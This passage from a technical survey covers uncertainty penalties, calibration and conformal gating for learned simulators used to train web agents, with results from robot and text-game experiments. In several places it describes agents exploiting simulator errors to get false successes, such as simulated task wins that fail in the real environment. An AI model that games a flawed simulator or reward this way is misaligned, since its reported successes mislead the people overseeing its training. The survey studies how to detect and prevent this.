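The penalty did not change the average return on the running task. It had the most effect where the policy had to leave the recorded behaviour, which is also where a web agent most needs protection. The penalty accounts for only part of the gap on the jumping task, because plain MBPO, which also has no penalty, scored 2,971. The evidence for the penalty is stronger on the turning task, where MBPO scored only 14.

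A penalty equal to the true prediction error shows how much a perfect uncertainty estimate could improve the return. This penalty raised the return by 9% on the running task but didn't raise it on the jumping task. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that the size of an error doesn't determine whether it leads to a bad decision.

Two details limit how far these results apply to the web. On the jumping and turning tasks, Yu and colleagues generated the simulated rollouts with random actions because this worked better than using the policy being trained. A web agent that trains on its own rollouts steers the simulator towards the simulator's errors much more directly. The benefit also disappeared as the new task moved further from the data. At a 45-degree turn, the penalized policy's return was still close to that of the best recorded attempt (2,571 against 3,169), but at 60 degrees it was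 far lower (841 against 1,954), and at 90 degrees it was negative.

MOReL, which ends a rollout at an uncertain state, had much higher published scores on the hopping task than MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list 95.4 for MOReL and 28.0 for MOPO on data from a half-trained policy. They point out that MOReL's observations included a velocity reading that the benchmark normally leaves out, and that the MOReL and MOPO papers used different dataset versions and different rules for choosing which policy to report. The scores therefore don't show that ending a rollout works better than subtracting a penalty.

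In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) criticize the common practice of tuning offline methods on the environment that the policy is not supposed to touch. Yu and colleagues, for example, tried rollout lengths of 1 and 5 and penalty weights of 1 and 5 on most D4RL datasets and reported the best result. Jackson and colleagues propose fixing the range of settings in advance and counting the test episodes used to choose among them. For a web agent, those episodes are attempts on live sites, so tuning λ requires some of the real interaction that the simulator was meant to avoid.

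They also note that model-based methods usually copy the rule for ending an episode (for example, when the robot has fallen) from the true environment. A web simulator has no such rule, so a judge model has to decide from simulated pages whether the task is complete.

### One autoregressive model or an ensemble

Benechehab and colleagues tested a dynamics model that is autoregressive, like a language model. It predicts the numbers describing the robot's next state one at a time:

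p(s′ | s, a) = Π_j p(s′_j | s′_1, …, s′_{j−1}, s, a).

The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and the penalty is computed from the standard deviations. The comparison included a single model that predicts all the numbers independently, and an ensemble of such models. The ensemble's penalty was chosen from three options: the largest standard deviation of any member, the largest gap between two members' means, and the standard deviation of the pooled prediction. Lu and colleagues had compared these and other formulas in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

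All policies were trained with MOPO on the hopping task. The table shows average scores over three seeds with 90% confidence intervals. A robot that only stands still scores about 30.

| Source of the recordings | Autoregressive model | Independent outputs | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 31.3 ± 0.4 | 17.5 ± 8.0 | 32.0 ± 0.2 |
| Half-trained policy | 67.0 ± 5.1 | 33.1 ± 4.8 | 14.1 ± 10.8 |
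| Training history of that policy | 70.6 ± 19.9 | 33.2 ± 1.5 | 29.0 ± 12.9 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 64.2 ± 20.4 | not run | 32.1 ± 0.5 |

The autoregressive model was also the best calibrated for one-step predictions. Its largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.06 to 0.13, compared with 0.19 to 0.23 for the ensemble. The ensemble overestimated its errors. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member already estimated its own error well, and that pooling the members added their disagreement to that estimate.

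The autoregressive model did worse over ten steps than the model with independent outputs on all three datasets where Benechehab and colleagues ran both. On the random data, it explained 50% of the variation in the true states, compared with 80% for the model with independent outputs and 94% for the ensemble. They think the policies still did well because the learning algorithm updates its value estimates one step at a time, so only one-step errors matter.

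That explanation is unfavorable for web agents that get one reward after a complete rollout, since they depend on accuracy over ten pages. The hopping robot is also deterministic, so any spread in the predictions reflects the model's own error, whereas the spread in a coupon prediction may reflect an expiry date stored on the server. The experiment does show that a well-calibrated model can supply a useful penalty without an ensemble, but it covers only one robot and three seeds, and the researchers picked each policy by its return in the true environment.

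### Ranking errors and measuring their size

Recent work on RWM-U, a simulator for four-legged robots, shows that an uncertainty estimate can rank errors well and still be far too small to work as a penalty. RWM-U makes five predictions of the next state and subtracts their standard deviation from the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that this standard deviation closely follows the prediction error.

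*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) checked the released model against recorded motion. Over 100 steps, ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. It also ranked errors better than the step number, which needs no ensemble. But at 100 steps only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

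A larger λ can correct a constant shortfall, but not one that grows along the rollout. If the designer wants the penalty to cover accumulated error and sets λ correctly for the first step, the penalty at step 100 is too small by a factor of almost five.

Singh traced part of the shortfall to how RWM-U runs its ensemble. The five members share 89% of their parameters, so they share many errors. After each step, the released code also averages the five predictions and gives every member that average as its next input. Disagreement at step 100 therefore measures uncertainty about only that step and leaves out errors from earlier steps. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

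Web simulators that all start from the page shown to the agent have the same limitation, because their disagreement about page ten doesn't include the chance that page three was wrong. A penalty that adds up the uncertainty of every page accounts for that chance, but a stopping rule that checks only the current page doesn't. Each simulator could instead continue separately from its own pages, but the next button to click may be missing from them, as it may be when replaying a web rollout.

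Singh also tried calibrating the uncertainty with a separate multiplier for each horizon, measured in steps. When the multipliers were fitted on nine recorded episodes and tested on the tenth, the share of errors within one standard deviation was within ten points of the expected 68% at every horizon. Large errors were still too common, since only 84% of errors at 100 steps were within two standard deviations, compared with the expected 95%. On episodes that the simulator had never seen, the multipliers worked in only 72 of 180 checks, although the pooled one-standard-deviation share at 100 steps was 67%.

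Singh trained no policies, so the effect of these corrections on an agent is unknown. Older evidence suggests that calibration helps an agent that can keep gathering data. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) recalibrated a dynamics model and reached leading performance on the running cheetah task with half as many real samples as the best earlier method. But calibration may not hold after further training, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends rechecking confidence after every policy update.

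### Sharp predictions in unfamiliar places

Robot simulators like RWM-U predict numbers. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that are closer to language models, because they describe the next state with categorical variables and give each possible value a probability. Wen and colleagues wanted an uncertainty estimate that rises when the simulator has had little training data for a situation, even if it gives one value most of the probability.

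Their method, LucidWM, converts the logits ℓ_i of each variable into amounts of evidence and computes a doubt u from the total:

S = Σ_i log(1 + exp ℓ_i) and u = W/(W + S).

With the constant W set to 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01 and evidence of 2 gives 0.5. One objection to LogTokU is that ordinary training doesn't fix the size of the logits. To avoid this problem, LucidWM adds a training term that pulls all evidence towards zero, so evidence stays high only for situations and actions that occur in the data.

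Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with seventeen other uncertainty readouts on four simulators. In one test, they trained the simulators in a maze, opened a sealed door and measured how well each readout separated the new room from familiar ones. LucidWM had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.96. Entropy scored 0.31 to 0.40 on three simulators and 0.75 on the fourth, and an ensemble of separately trained models, tested on one simulator, scored 0.21. A value below 0.5 means that the readout tended to be lower in the new room. The room had familiar walls, so the simulators made confident predictions there. An unfamiliar shop that uses a standard checkout template could mislead a web simulator in the same way.

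Without the extra training, the logit formula had AUROCs of 0.24, 0.37, 0.72 and 0.75 on the four simulators, so the logits of an ordinary language model may be an unreliable sign of missing knowledge. However, the test measures novelty rather than error, and a prediction in a new room can still be right.

In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced the agent's actions in simulated rollouts with random ones and divided each readout's new value by its old one. On a walking task with the simulator DreamerV3, LucidWM's doubt readout rose by 30% and entropy by 3%. These ratios are hard to compare, because a readout with a high baseline can perfectly tell random actions from the agent's own and still rise by only a few percent.

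In the test closest to a gate, Wen and colleagues simulated 15 steps from each of 480 real states, discarded the fifth of steps with the worst uncertainty scores, and measured how much this lowered the average actual error. Discarding the latest steps in each rollout worked about as well as using entropy or LucidWM. When they compared only steps at the same depth, entropy barely reduced the error on two of three tasks, while LucidWM still reduced it by up to 23%. Tests of an uncertainty signal on web rollouts should therefore compare it with each page's position in the rollout.

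An agent can also use LucidWM's uncertainty estimates to decide when to turn back. In a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule needed 362. This comparison is based on a single pair of runs, but across two altered mazes, 143 of the 145 times the agent turned back were in a changed area.

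Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, had more success with simple signals. They trained a video simulator with 350 million parameters on 200 control tasks and computed three quantities for each prediction:

- how much the prediction changes when the simulator decodes it into an image and encodes it again
- how much it moves during the last steps of the generation process
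- how much it varies between random seeds, which is close to measuring agreement between samples

Each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of the simulated video, across 9,000 held-out sequences. These results probably differ from Wen and colleagues' because Hansen and Wang's sequences came from tasks that the simulator had trained on, while Wen and colleagues used altered mazes and random actions. Pooling 200 tasks can also raise the correlation, since a signal can score well just by separating easy tasks from hard ones.

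Scenes with a lot of movement raised all three signals whether or not the prediction was wrong, so Hansen and Wang divided each signal by the typical amount of change in the task. On the web, one could divide by the number of page elements an action normally changes. Without this, a search that replaces the whole page would appear more uncertain than a click for which the model predicts one wrong price.

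They then used the first signal to decide what data to collect. On ten new tasks, an agent planning with the original simulator scored an average of 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the simulator trained on 50 real attempts per task, chosen for high uncertainty, the score rose to 0.325. Training on attempts by expert policies instead raised it to 0.362, and training on random attempts lowered it to 0.228. An uncertainty signal can therefore be useful for choosing data even if it is too inaccurate to use as a penalty, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary visit to a real site.

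### Cutting and filtering rollouts

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* applies a stopping rule while the simulator is training. The simulator predicts several steps ahead, and the rollout ends once five prediction heads disagree more than they did at the second step after a warm-up period. Rollouts start short and lengthen as the heads disagree less.

On data from a four-legged robot, using an uncertainty estimate to lengthen rollouts gradually took 72% fewer rollout steps than always predicting 32 steps ahead. It also lowered the error over 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. But the simulator was just as accurate when the researchers replayed the same sequence of rollout lengths without measuring uncertainty, so the benefit came from the gradual lengthening, and the uncertainty estimate served only to find a good schedule. Policies trained in the adaptive simulator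 were not clearly better than those trained in the ordinary one.

A stopping rule also needs a sensible threshold. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) describes a robot system that predicts up to ten steps and stops when the variance between sampled futures exceeds its 90th percentile on the training data. If each step had an independent 10% chance of exceeding that level, 65% of full-length rollouts would stop early even in familiar situations. Stopping early does little harm to a robot that soon observes the real scene, but it would cut short most of a web agent's long training tasks.

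In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues set a separate uncertainty threshold for each step of a rollout, because uncertainty normally grows along the rollout. They train five small networks alongside DreamerV3 to predict the next observation in compressed form, and use the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty. They flag a state if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that step. The policy doesn't train on a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. This worked better than one threshold for all steps.

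In a driving simulator, an agent that combined the filter with a bonus for exploring uncertain states earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for plain DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. On six robot-control tasks, the agent's average score was 608, up from 457. In a separate test on the driving task, the filter alone and the bonus alone each improved on DreamerV3, and the two together did best.

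The bonus makes sense because the agent keeps driving in the true environment, where its mistakes help correct the simulator. If a web agent trained only on simulated pages, it would still get the bonus, but the simulator would not be corrected. The filter also has problems on the web. In a ten-page rollout, one false coupon page is only 10% of the pages, so the rollout stays in the training data. The filter's threshold depends on a running average of uncertainty, so if the agent moves to a kind of site where every prediction is doubtful, the threshold rises and the filter flags fewer pages.

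### From robot states to web pages

In most of these experiments, the distance between two predictions has a physical meaning. If five networks predict slightly different knee angles, their variance is a reasonable measure of uncertainty and their average is a possible angle. Web pages can't be averaged this way, since no page is halfway between "Coupon applied" and "Coupon expired". Even for numbers, a small error can matter more than a large one. If headphones must cost less than $45 and the real total is $46, a prediction of $44 is off by only $2 but produces a false success, while a prediction of $60 is off by $14 and does not.

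Ensembles were also easier to train than they are with language models. Yu and colleagues trained seven networks, each with four layers of 200 units, and kept the best five. Each network has on the order of 100,000 weights, so a designer can train every one from scratch.

MOPO's robot tasks give a reward at nearly every step, so the method can lower the reward of one uncertain transition without changing the others. A web task with a single reward at the end doesn't allow this.

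Finally, the physics engine follows the same rules during recording, training and testing, but a shop can change its checkout after the simulator has been trained. The simulator's predictions and uncertainty estimates stay the same, so its high confidence in a page may no longer be justified. Something similar can happen even with robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* reports that RWM-U's released simulator was no more accurate than always predicting the average state when tested on the paper's own recordings of the same type of robot.

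## Measurements of calibration in language models and simulators

Web pages have no natural distance between them, as robot states do, so the designer needs a rule for deciding when a predicted page is wrong. Every measurement of a confidence signal depends on this rule.

### What counts as a wrong page

In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues apply the strictest rule, exact match, separately to the message an environment returns and to the stored state after the action. They give the simulator the full current state and the action's code, so missing information can't explain most of its errors. Each of the seven models predicted the state correctly on at least 97% of operations that leave it unchanged. But when an operation changed one or two fields, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the state right only 22% of the time, falling to 8.5% for three to six changes and 4% for seven to twelve.

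With three to six changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the message right 76.5% of the time, far more often than it got the state right. An agent could therefore read "Address updated" while the simulator's record held the wrong address, and the mistake would show up only at checkout. A test that compares only messages would count the step as right. Exact match can also be too harsh. After failed actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always predicted the state correctly but matched the message only 15% of the time, because it left out the structure around the error text.

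A second rule compares only the changes. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) list the elements that an action changed in the accessibility tree and compare them with the predicted changes. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, recall is the share of real changes that the simulator predicted, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose clicking "Apply" changes three elements and the simulator predicts four changes, two of them correctly. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. Copying unchanged text no longer inflates the score, but getting a total wrong lowers it no more than getting a banner wrong.

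Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, instead ask whether the agent would act differently on the predicted page. They removed either irrelevant content or the item the agent needed next, then scored the altered pages with several measures. A useful measure should give lower scores to the pages missing the needed item.

| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Needed item removed |
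|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4o judge, shown only the content | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Agreement of the agent's next action | 0.600 | 0.370 |
| Behavior consistency | 0.763 | 0.100 |

The first three measures prefer the page that breaks the task, because most of its words are still there. Behavior consistency takes the next action from a recorded session and has a fixed language model, the reference agent, compute the action's average log-probability per token. With ℓ_real for this average after the real page and ℓ_pred after the predicted one, the score is

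B = exp(−|ℓ_pred − ℓ_real|).

If the tokens of "click Checkout" have a geometric mean probability of 0.8 after the real page and 0.2 after the predicted page, B is 0.25. The score also falls when the predicted page makes the action too likely.

But B tests only one action. A careless reference agent may click "Checkout" whether the total is $40 or $50, so the false discount scores near 1 even though it turns a failed task into a success. For a reward penalty, it makes sense to count a page as wrong if it changes either the agent's next action or the judge's verdict.

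Huang and colleagues also tested whole rollouts, by choosing actions in the simulator and then replaying them in the real environment. Their baseline simulator exactly predicted 79% of single pages in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of the 29 tasks that the model Qwen3-8B solved in the real environment, only 10 succeeded on replay. After the simulator was trained on B, this number rose to 14, while the share of pages it predicted exactly hardly changed.

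In TextWorld, a text game, the small model Qwen3-0.6B appeared to solve 85 of 200 tasks in the baseline simulator but solved none in the real game. Training the simulator on B cut the false successes to 19. These results show that a simulator can produce many false successes even with an agent that hasn't trained to exploit it.

### Calibration error, ranking and coverage

Once each prediction has a label, right or wrong, the designer can test a confidence signal. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If bin b holds n_b of the n predictions,

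ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

*RLVR-World* and EnvSimBench measure only how often a simulator is right, so they supply correctness labels but not the ECE. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) computes ECE from confidence scores derived from semantic entropy, using ten equal-width bins.

If the simulator predicts 100 coupon pages with a confidence of 0.97 and 40 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.57. But errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 80 search pages and 20 coupon pages, each predicted with a confidence of 0.9, and the simulator gets all the search pages and half the coupon pages right. The bin's accuracy is 0.9, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though confidence is 0.4 too high for the coupon pages. The designer should therefore compute ECE separately for each kind of action.

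AUROC measures only ranking, so it stays the same if every uncertainty score is divided by ten. It also doesn't depend on how common errors are. A risk-coverage curve, which does depend on the error rate, shows the share of pages the gate accepts at each threshold (coverage) and the error rate among them (selective risk). Suppose a threshold rejects 80% of wrong pages and 10% of right ones. If 5% of all pages are wrong, 1.2% of the accepted pages are wrong. If 40% are wrong, as might happen on an unfamiliar site, 12.9% of the accepted pages are wrong, even though the signal ranks pages equally well.

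The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. A stopping rule uses only one threshold, so the risk and coverage at that threshold matter more than the average.

A stopping rule can work with a badly scaled signal because the designer can adjust the threshold. For example, the threshold that Zhang and colleagues apply to sequence confidence in WorldEvolver need not correspond to a particular error rate. For a penalty, the scale matters too, because no single λ can correct scores that are right for search pages but ten times too small for coupons.

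### Confidence in answers and predictions

In recent tests, uncertainty scores for language models' answers separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well but were poorly calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared many uncertainty methods. On one dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.66, sequence probability had 0.68 and 0.52, and confidence stated in words had 0.58 and 0.63. The model was wrong on most of this dataset, which makes large calibration errors easier to produce, but a penalty that used these scores directly would still be far too small.

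The ranking of uncertainty signals can depend on the metric. Ding tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement between samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence had the better AURC (0.30 compared with 0.44, where lower is better). With so few questions, neither difference is reliable. On competition mathematics, the model gave a readable confidence for only 3 of 50 problems.

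Fine-tuning on the task can greatly improve calibration. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) used two Ministral 3 models to predict how readers of a Luxembourgish news site would rate a comment, given their earlier ratings. When given only examples in the prompt, both models were overconfident and did worse than a simple statistical baseline. The 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter model but less well calibrated. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.536 to 0.758 and cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.2 to 0.006.

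This task resembles predicting a web simulator's outcome label because both require choosing one answer from a short list. Ko and colleagues also found that predictions of program results were correct more often when the model's confidence in its first token was higher. Neither result shows that calibration holds when an agent chooses the inputs.

Calibration on single pages also doesn't give the probability that a whole rollout is correct, as Lin and colleagues show for agents' steps. If each of ten pages has a calibrated confidence of 0.9, all ten are correct 35% of the time when their errors are independent, but 90% of the time when the errors always occur together. Lin and colleagues therefore measure calibration at several checkpoints during a run. Across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, they found that averaging over all checkpoints can hide overconfidence that appears only late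 in a run.

### Foresight, step depth and task difficulty

A high AUROC on rollouts can come from information that has little to do with the page. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. The training reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success.

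The table shows AUROCs on recorded attempts. The "depth and length" column uses only the step number and the length of the output. The last column uses what remains of the trained confidence after removing the part that depth and length predict. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks.

| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Depth and length | Trained, depth and length removed |
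|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Step depth works well because failed attempts usually run longer. On ALFWorld, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of live attempts, but those attempts made up only 5.7% of all steps. Failed attempts must therefore have been about four times as long on average, so a late step almost certainly came from a failed attempt.

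Task difficulty is the other confound. Hathidara controls for it by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and controls for depth by comparing only steps with the same number. In live ALFWorld training, four versions of the confidence reward raised the pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, but the within-task AUROC did not detectably improve from its untrained value of 0.606. The agent had learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a task were going badly. On TextWorld, the within-task AUROC did improve early in the attempt.

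The within-task score is the relevant one for GRPO training, because a signal that tracks only task difficulty lowers every reward in the group equally and so has no effect. For a web simulator, the equivalent test compares correct and incorrect pages from the same task at the same step. Comparing pages that follow the same kind of action is also useful, because a signal may just assign more uncertainty to every checkout page than to every search page.

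Calibration scores also need to be checked against the base rate. In the live ALFWorld runs, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, close to the 5.7% base rate. Much of the gain therefore came from learning that most steps belong to failures. Discrimination also improved somewhat. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

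### Language models as numeric dynamics models

In *Zero-Shot Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Large Language Models*, Benechehab, Attia El Hili and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model's probabilities can describe the motion of a simulated robot. They gave Llama 3 models the robot's past readings as numbers and had them predict the next ones, without fine-tuning. Llama 3's vocabulary has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so the token probabilities form a distribution over possible readings. The researchers first combined the robot's readings into uncorrelated quantities, which the model could predict separately.

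They tested quantile calibration, which requires the true value to fall below the predicted 10% quantile 10% of the time, below the 20% quantile 20% of the time, and so on. Llama 3 8B came close for one foot joint of the running cheetah robot. Averaged over seven robot datasets, however, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is zero for perfect calibration, was 0.45 to 0.48 for the version that included actions and 0.55 for a small trained network. The language models were better calibrated than the network but still far from perfect.

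In one example, Benechehab and colleagues found that the language model needed about 70 real steps from the same robot before its forecasts settled. A web simulator has less information to use, because a rollout starts from one real page and its outcomes are often categories such as "accepted" or "expired", which cannot be predicted from nearby numbers.

### Reinforcement learning on prediction accuracy

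Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulator, with the accuracy of its predictions as the reward. The simulator was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had already been trained on worked examples. When it predicted changes to web pages, precision rose from 49% to 73%, recall from 56% to about 65%, and F1 from 50% to 65%. A look-ahead agent that used the simulator succeeded on 14.3% of WebArena tasks, up from 12.1%. In text games, accuracy rose from 39% to 84% where the action left the state unchanged, but only from 24% to 34% where it changed the state, and those are the transitions that matter more for the coupon.

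An accuracy reward encourages a simulator to always predict the most likely outcome instead of matching the true probabilities. If 40% of coupons work, a simulator that predicts acceptance 40% of the time is right in 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of cases, while one that always predicts "expired" is right in 60%. The reward favours the second simulator, even though its entropy is zero and an agent trained in it never learns that coupons can work. In ordinary next-token training, by contrast, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

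The nearest measurements come from mathematics and agent tasks. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the model's average confidence also rose, even on wrong answers, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. In Hathidara's experiments on recorded attempts, average token entropy fell about sixfold during training. Before training, entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did. Afterwards, its AUROC was 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, so entropy tended to be lower on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones.

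*RLVR-World* contains one indirect sign of the same narrowing. When Wu and colleagues drew many videos from their robot simulator and kept the best, the version without reinforcement learning overtook the trained one at around 100 samples. The trained simulator may have been producing fewer distinct futures, which would raise agreement between samples even if it had learned nothing new. A designer who trains a simulator with reinforcement learning should measure its calibration again before using its probabilities in a penalty.

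### A conformal threshold from 199 transitions

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty score into a threshold with a guaranteed error level, without assuming that the simulator's probabilities are right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the method. Suppose the designer has 199 real transitions that the simulator hasn't trained on, each with a page, an action and the outcome that followed. The score of transition i is

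s_i = 1 − p(y_i),

where p(y_i) is the probability the simulator gave to the real outcome. For an error level α = 10%, the designer sorts the scores and takes the one at rank

⌈(199 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 180.

If the 180th smallest score is 0.85, the simulator keeps every outcome with a probability of at least 0.15. For the coupon, whose outcomes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps "accepted" and "expired". A stopping rule could end the rollout whenever the simulator keeps more than one outcome.

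The guarantee holds because, if the new transition comes from the same distribution as the other 199, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. So it has at least a 180 in 200 chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case the set contains the real outcome. This 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new transitions. For a particular sample of 199, the true coverage typically varies by about two percentage points either way. The transitions should come from many separate sessions, since 199 steps from a few visits to one shop contain much less information.

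The guarantee limits the overall error rate, but not which pages contain the errors. If an overconfident simulator gives "accepted" a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that outcome and the gate lets the page through. Suppose the gate lets through 600 of 1,000 new pages, and the sets miss the real outcome on 100 of the 1,000. If 90 of those misses are among the 600, 15% of the pages let through are wrong and the 90% guarantee still holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage among selected cases can be far below the nominal rate.

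The designer can bound the error rate among accepted pages by choosing the gate on one set of transitions and testing it on another. If the gate accepts 119 of 199 new transitions and 6 of the accepted predictions are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, and the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is just under 10%. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops conformal methods for the harder case in which the selection rule depends on the calibration data.

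### Why the guarantee lapses

Training an agent changes the pages and actions that the simulator has to predict. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect of this kind of shift using a fixed world model of a robot arm. They calibrated the model on a sample that favoured small movements and tested it on one that favoured large movements, where it made larger errors. Under the strongest shift, coverage fell to 55.0%, against a target of 90%.

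If the environment still responds to each action in the same way, weighting the calibration transitions can correct for the shift. For state s and action a, the weight is

w(s, a) = [d_new(s)/d_old(s)] × [π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)],

where d is how often a policy visits the state and π is its probability of choosing the action. The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, counting the new transition's own weight as if its score were infinite. Mittal and Gupta restored coverage to 91.0% with exact weights and 90.9% with weights from a classifier that learned to tell old states and actions from new ones. The classifier doesn't need to know the outcomes.

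The correction reduces the effective sample size. In their experiment, the effective number of calibration transitions fell from 500 to 73. The loss could be larger in the coupon example. If recorded users clicked "Apply" on 2% of cart visits and the trained agent does so on 40%, about 4 of the 199 calibration transitions show that click. Each of those gets a weight of 20, while the others get about 0.6, so the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 24. If no recorded user ever clicked "Apply", weighting cannot help, because there are no transitions with that click to weight.

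Mittal and Gupta's shift was also unusually easy to estimate, because it depended on a single known feature, the size of the movement. On the web, the designer would have to estimate how often each of the two policies visits whole pages. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are hard to evaluate in high dimensions, and that this has limited practical use of these methods.

Rollouts add a further shift because the calibration transitions start from real pages, while after the first step the simulator predicts from pages it generated. A change to the website is harder to correct for, since the same click on the same page now has a different outcome. If the checkout changes, the designer can't learn how the new one works by reweighting old transitions and needs transitions from the updated site.

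### Recalibrating with a few real transitions

The designer can collect fresh transitions by running the current agent on test accounts, stopping before any purchase or other irreversible action. At each step, the simulator predicts the next page from the current real page, and the designer compares the prediction with the actual next page. Some of these runs should repeat the actions from simulated rollouts that the judge accepted. Replaying such a rollout until the real page differs from the simulated one also shows where the simulation went wrong.

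A small sample is enough for a rough check. If coverage is still 90%, 50 fresh transitions should contain about five misses, and the chance of ten or more is only 2.5%. Ten or more misses would therefore be a good reason to recalibrate. But if coverage has dropped to 80%, this check detects the drop only about 56% of the time. Setting a new 90% threshold requires at least nine transitions, and with exactly nine, the threshold is the largest score.

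Collecting fresh data once isn't enough either, because a new threshold changes which rollouts the agent trains on, and the agent then visits different pages. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes methods from control that collect calibration data under the current policy, update the policy, and allow for how much the update could change the scores. These methods need a known limit on that change, which is hard to obtain when one click can lead to an entirely different page.

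Rescaling all the probabilities may not correct the coupon prediction. With two outcomes, a higher temperature can lower the 0.97 for "accepted" towards 0.50 but never to the true 0.40, because it preserves the order of the probabilities. It also makes the simulator less confident about search pages that it predicts well. Records of past predictions can give a more specific correction. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a model looks up 50 of its own past tasks that resemble the current one and on which it stated a similar confidence. The share it got right is one estimate of its chance of success. The method averages this share with the confidence the model restates after reading those records.

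Across nine benchmarks and four models, this method ranked answers at least as well as agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, with much lower calibration error. Discarding the 10% of agent attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points. A web designer could keep the same kind of record for simulated pages. If 50 similar coupon clicks had a predicted acceptance rate of about 97% but only 20 of the coupons worked, the corrected probability would be 40%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points.

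Zhang and colleagues found that records from another model usually work almost as well as a model's own, but fail where the two models make different errors. After retraining the simulator, the designer can refresh the record by rerunning the simulator on the stored pages and actions. This doesn't require visiting the sites again, but it works only if the sites haven't changed and the simulator hasn't been trained on those transitions.

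## Experiments that gate language world models by confidence

Researchers have tested whether confidence signals help an agent by using them to accept or reject a language simulator's predictions and then measuring how well the agent does. The simulators cover text games, machine-learning programs and tool calls.

### Hiding doubtful predictions in text games

WorldEvolver, the simulator from Zhang and colleagues, predicts what a player will read after an action in ALFWorld or in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The agent drafts an action, and the simulator predicts the result. The agent reads the prediction before making its final choice only if the prediction's sequence confidence reaches a threshold. All weights stay fixed, but the simulator's prompt includes the five most similar earlier steps and some rules that a language model wrote after earlier mistakes.

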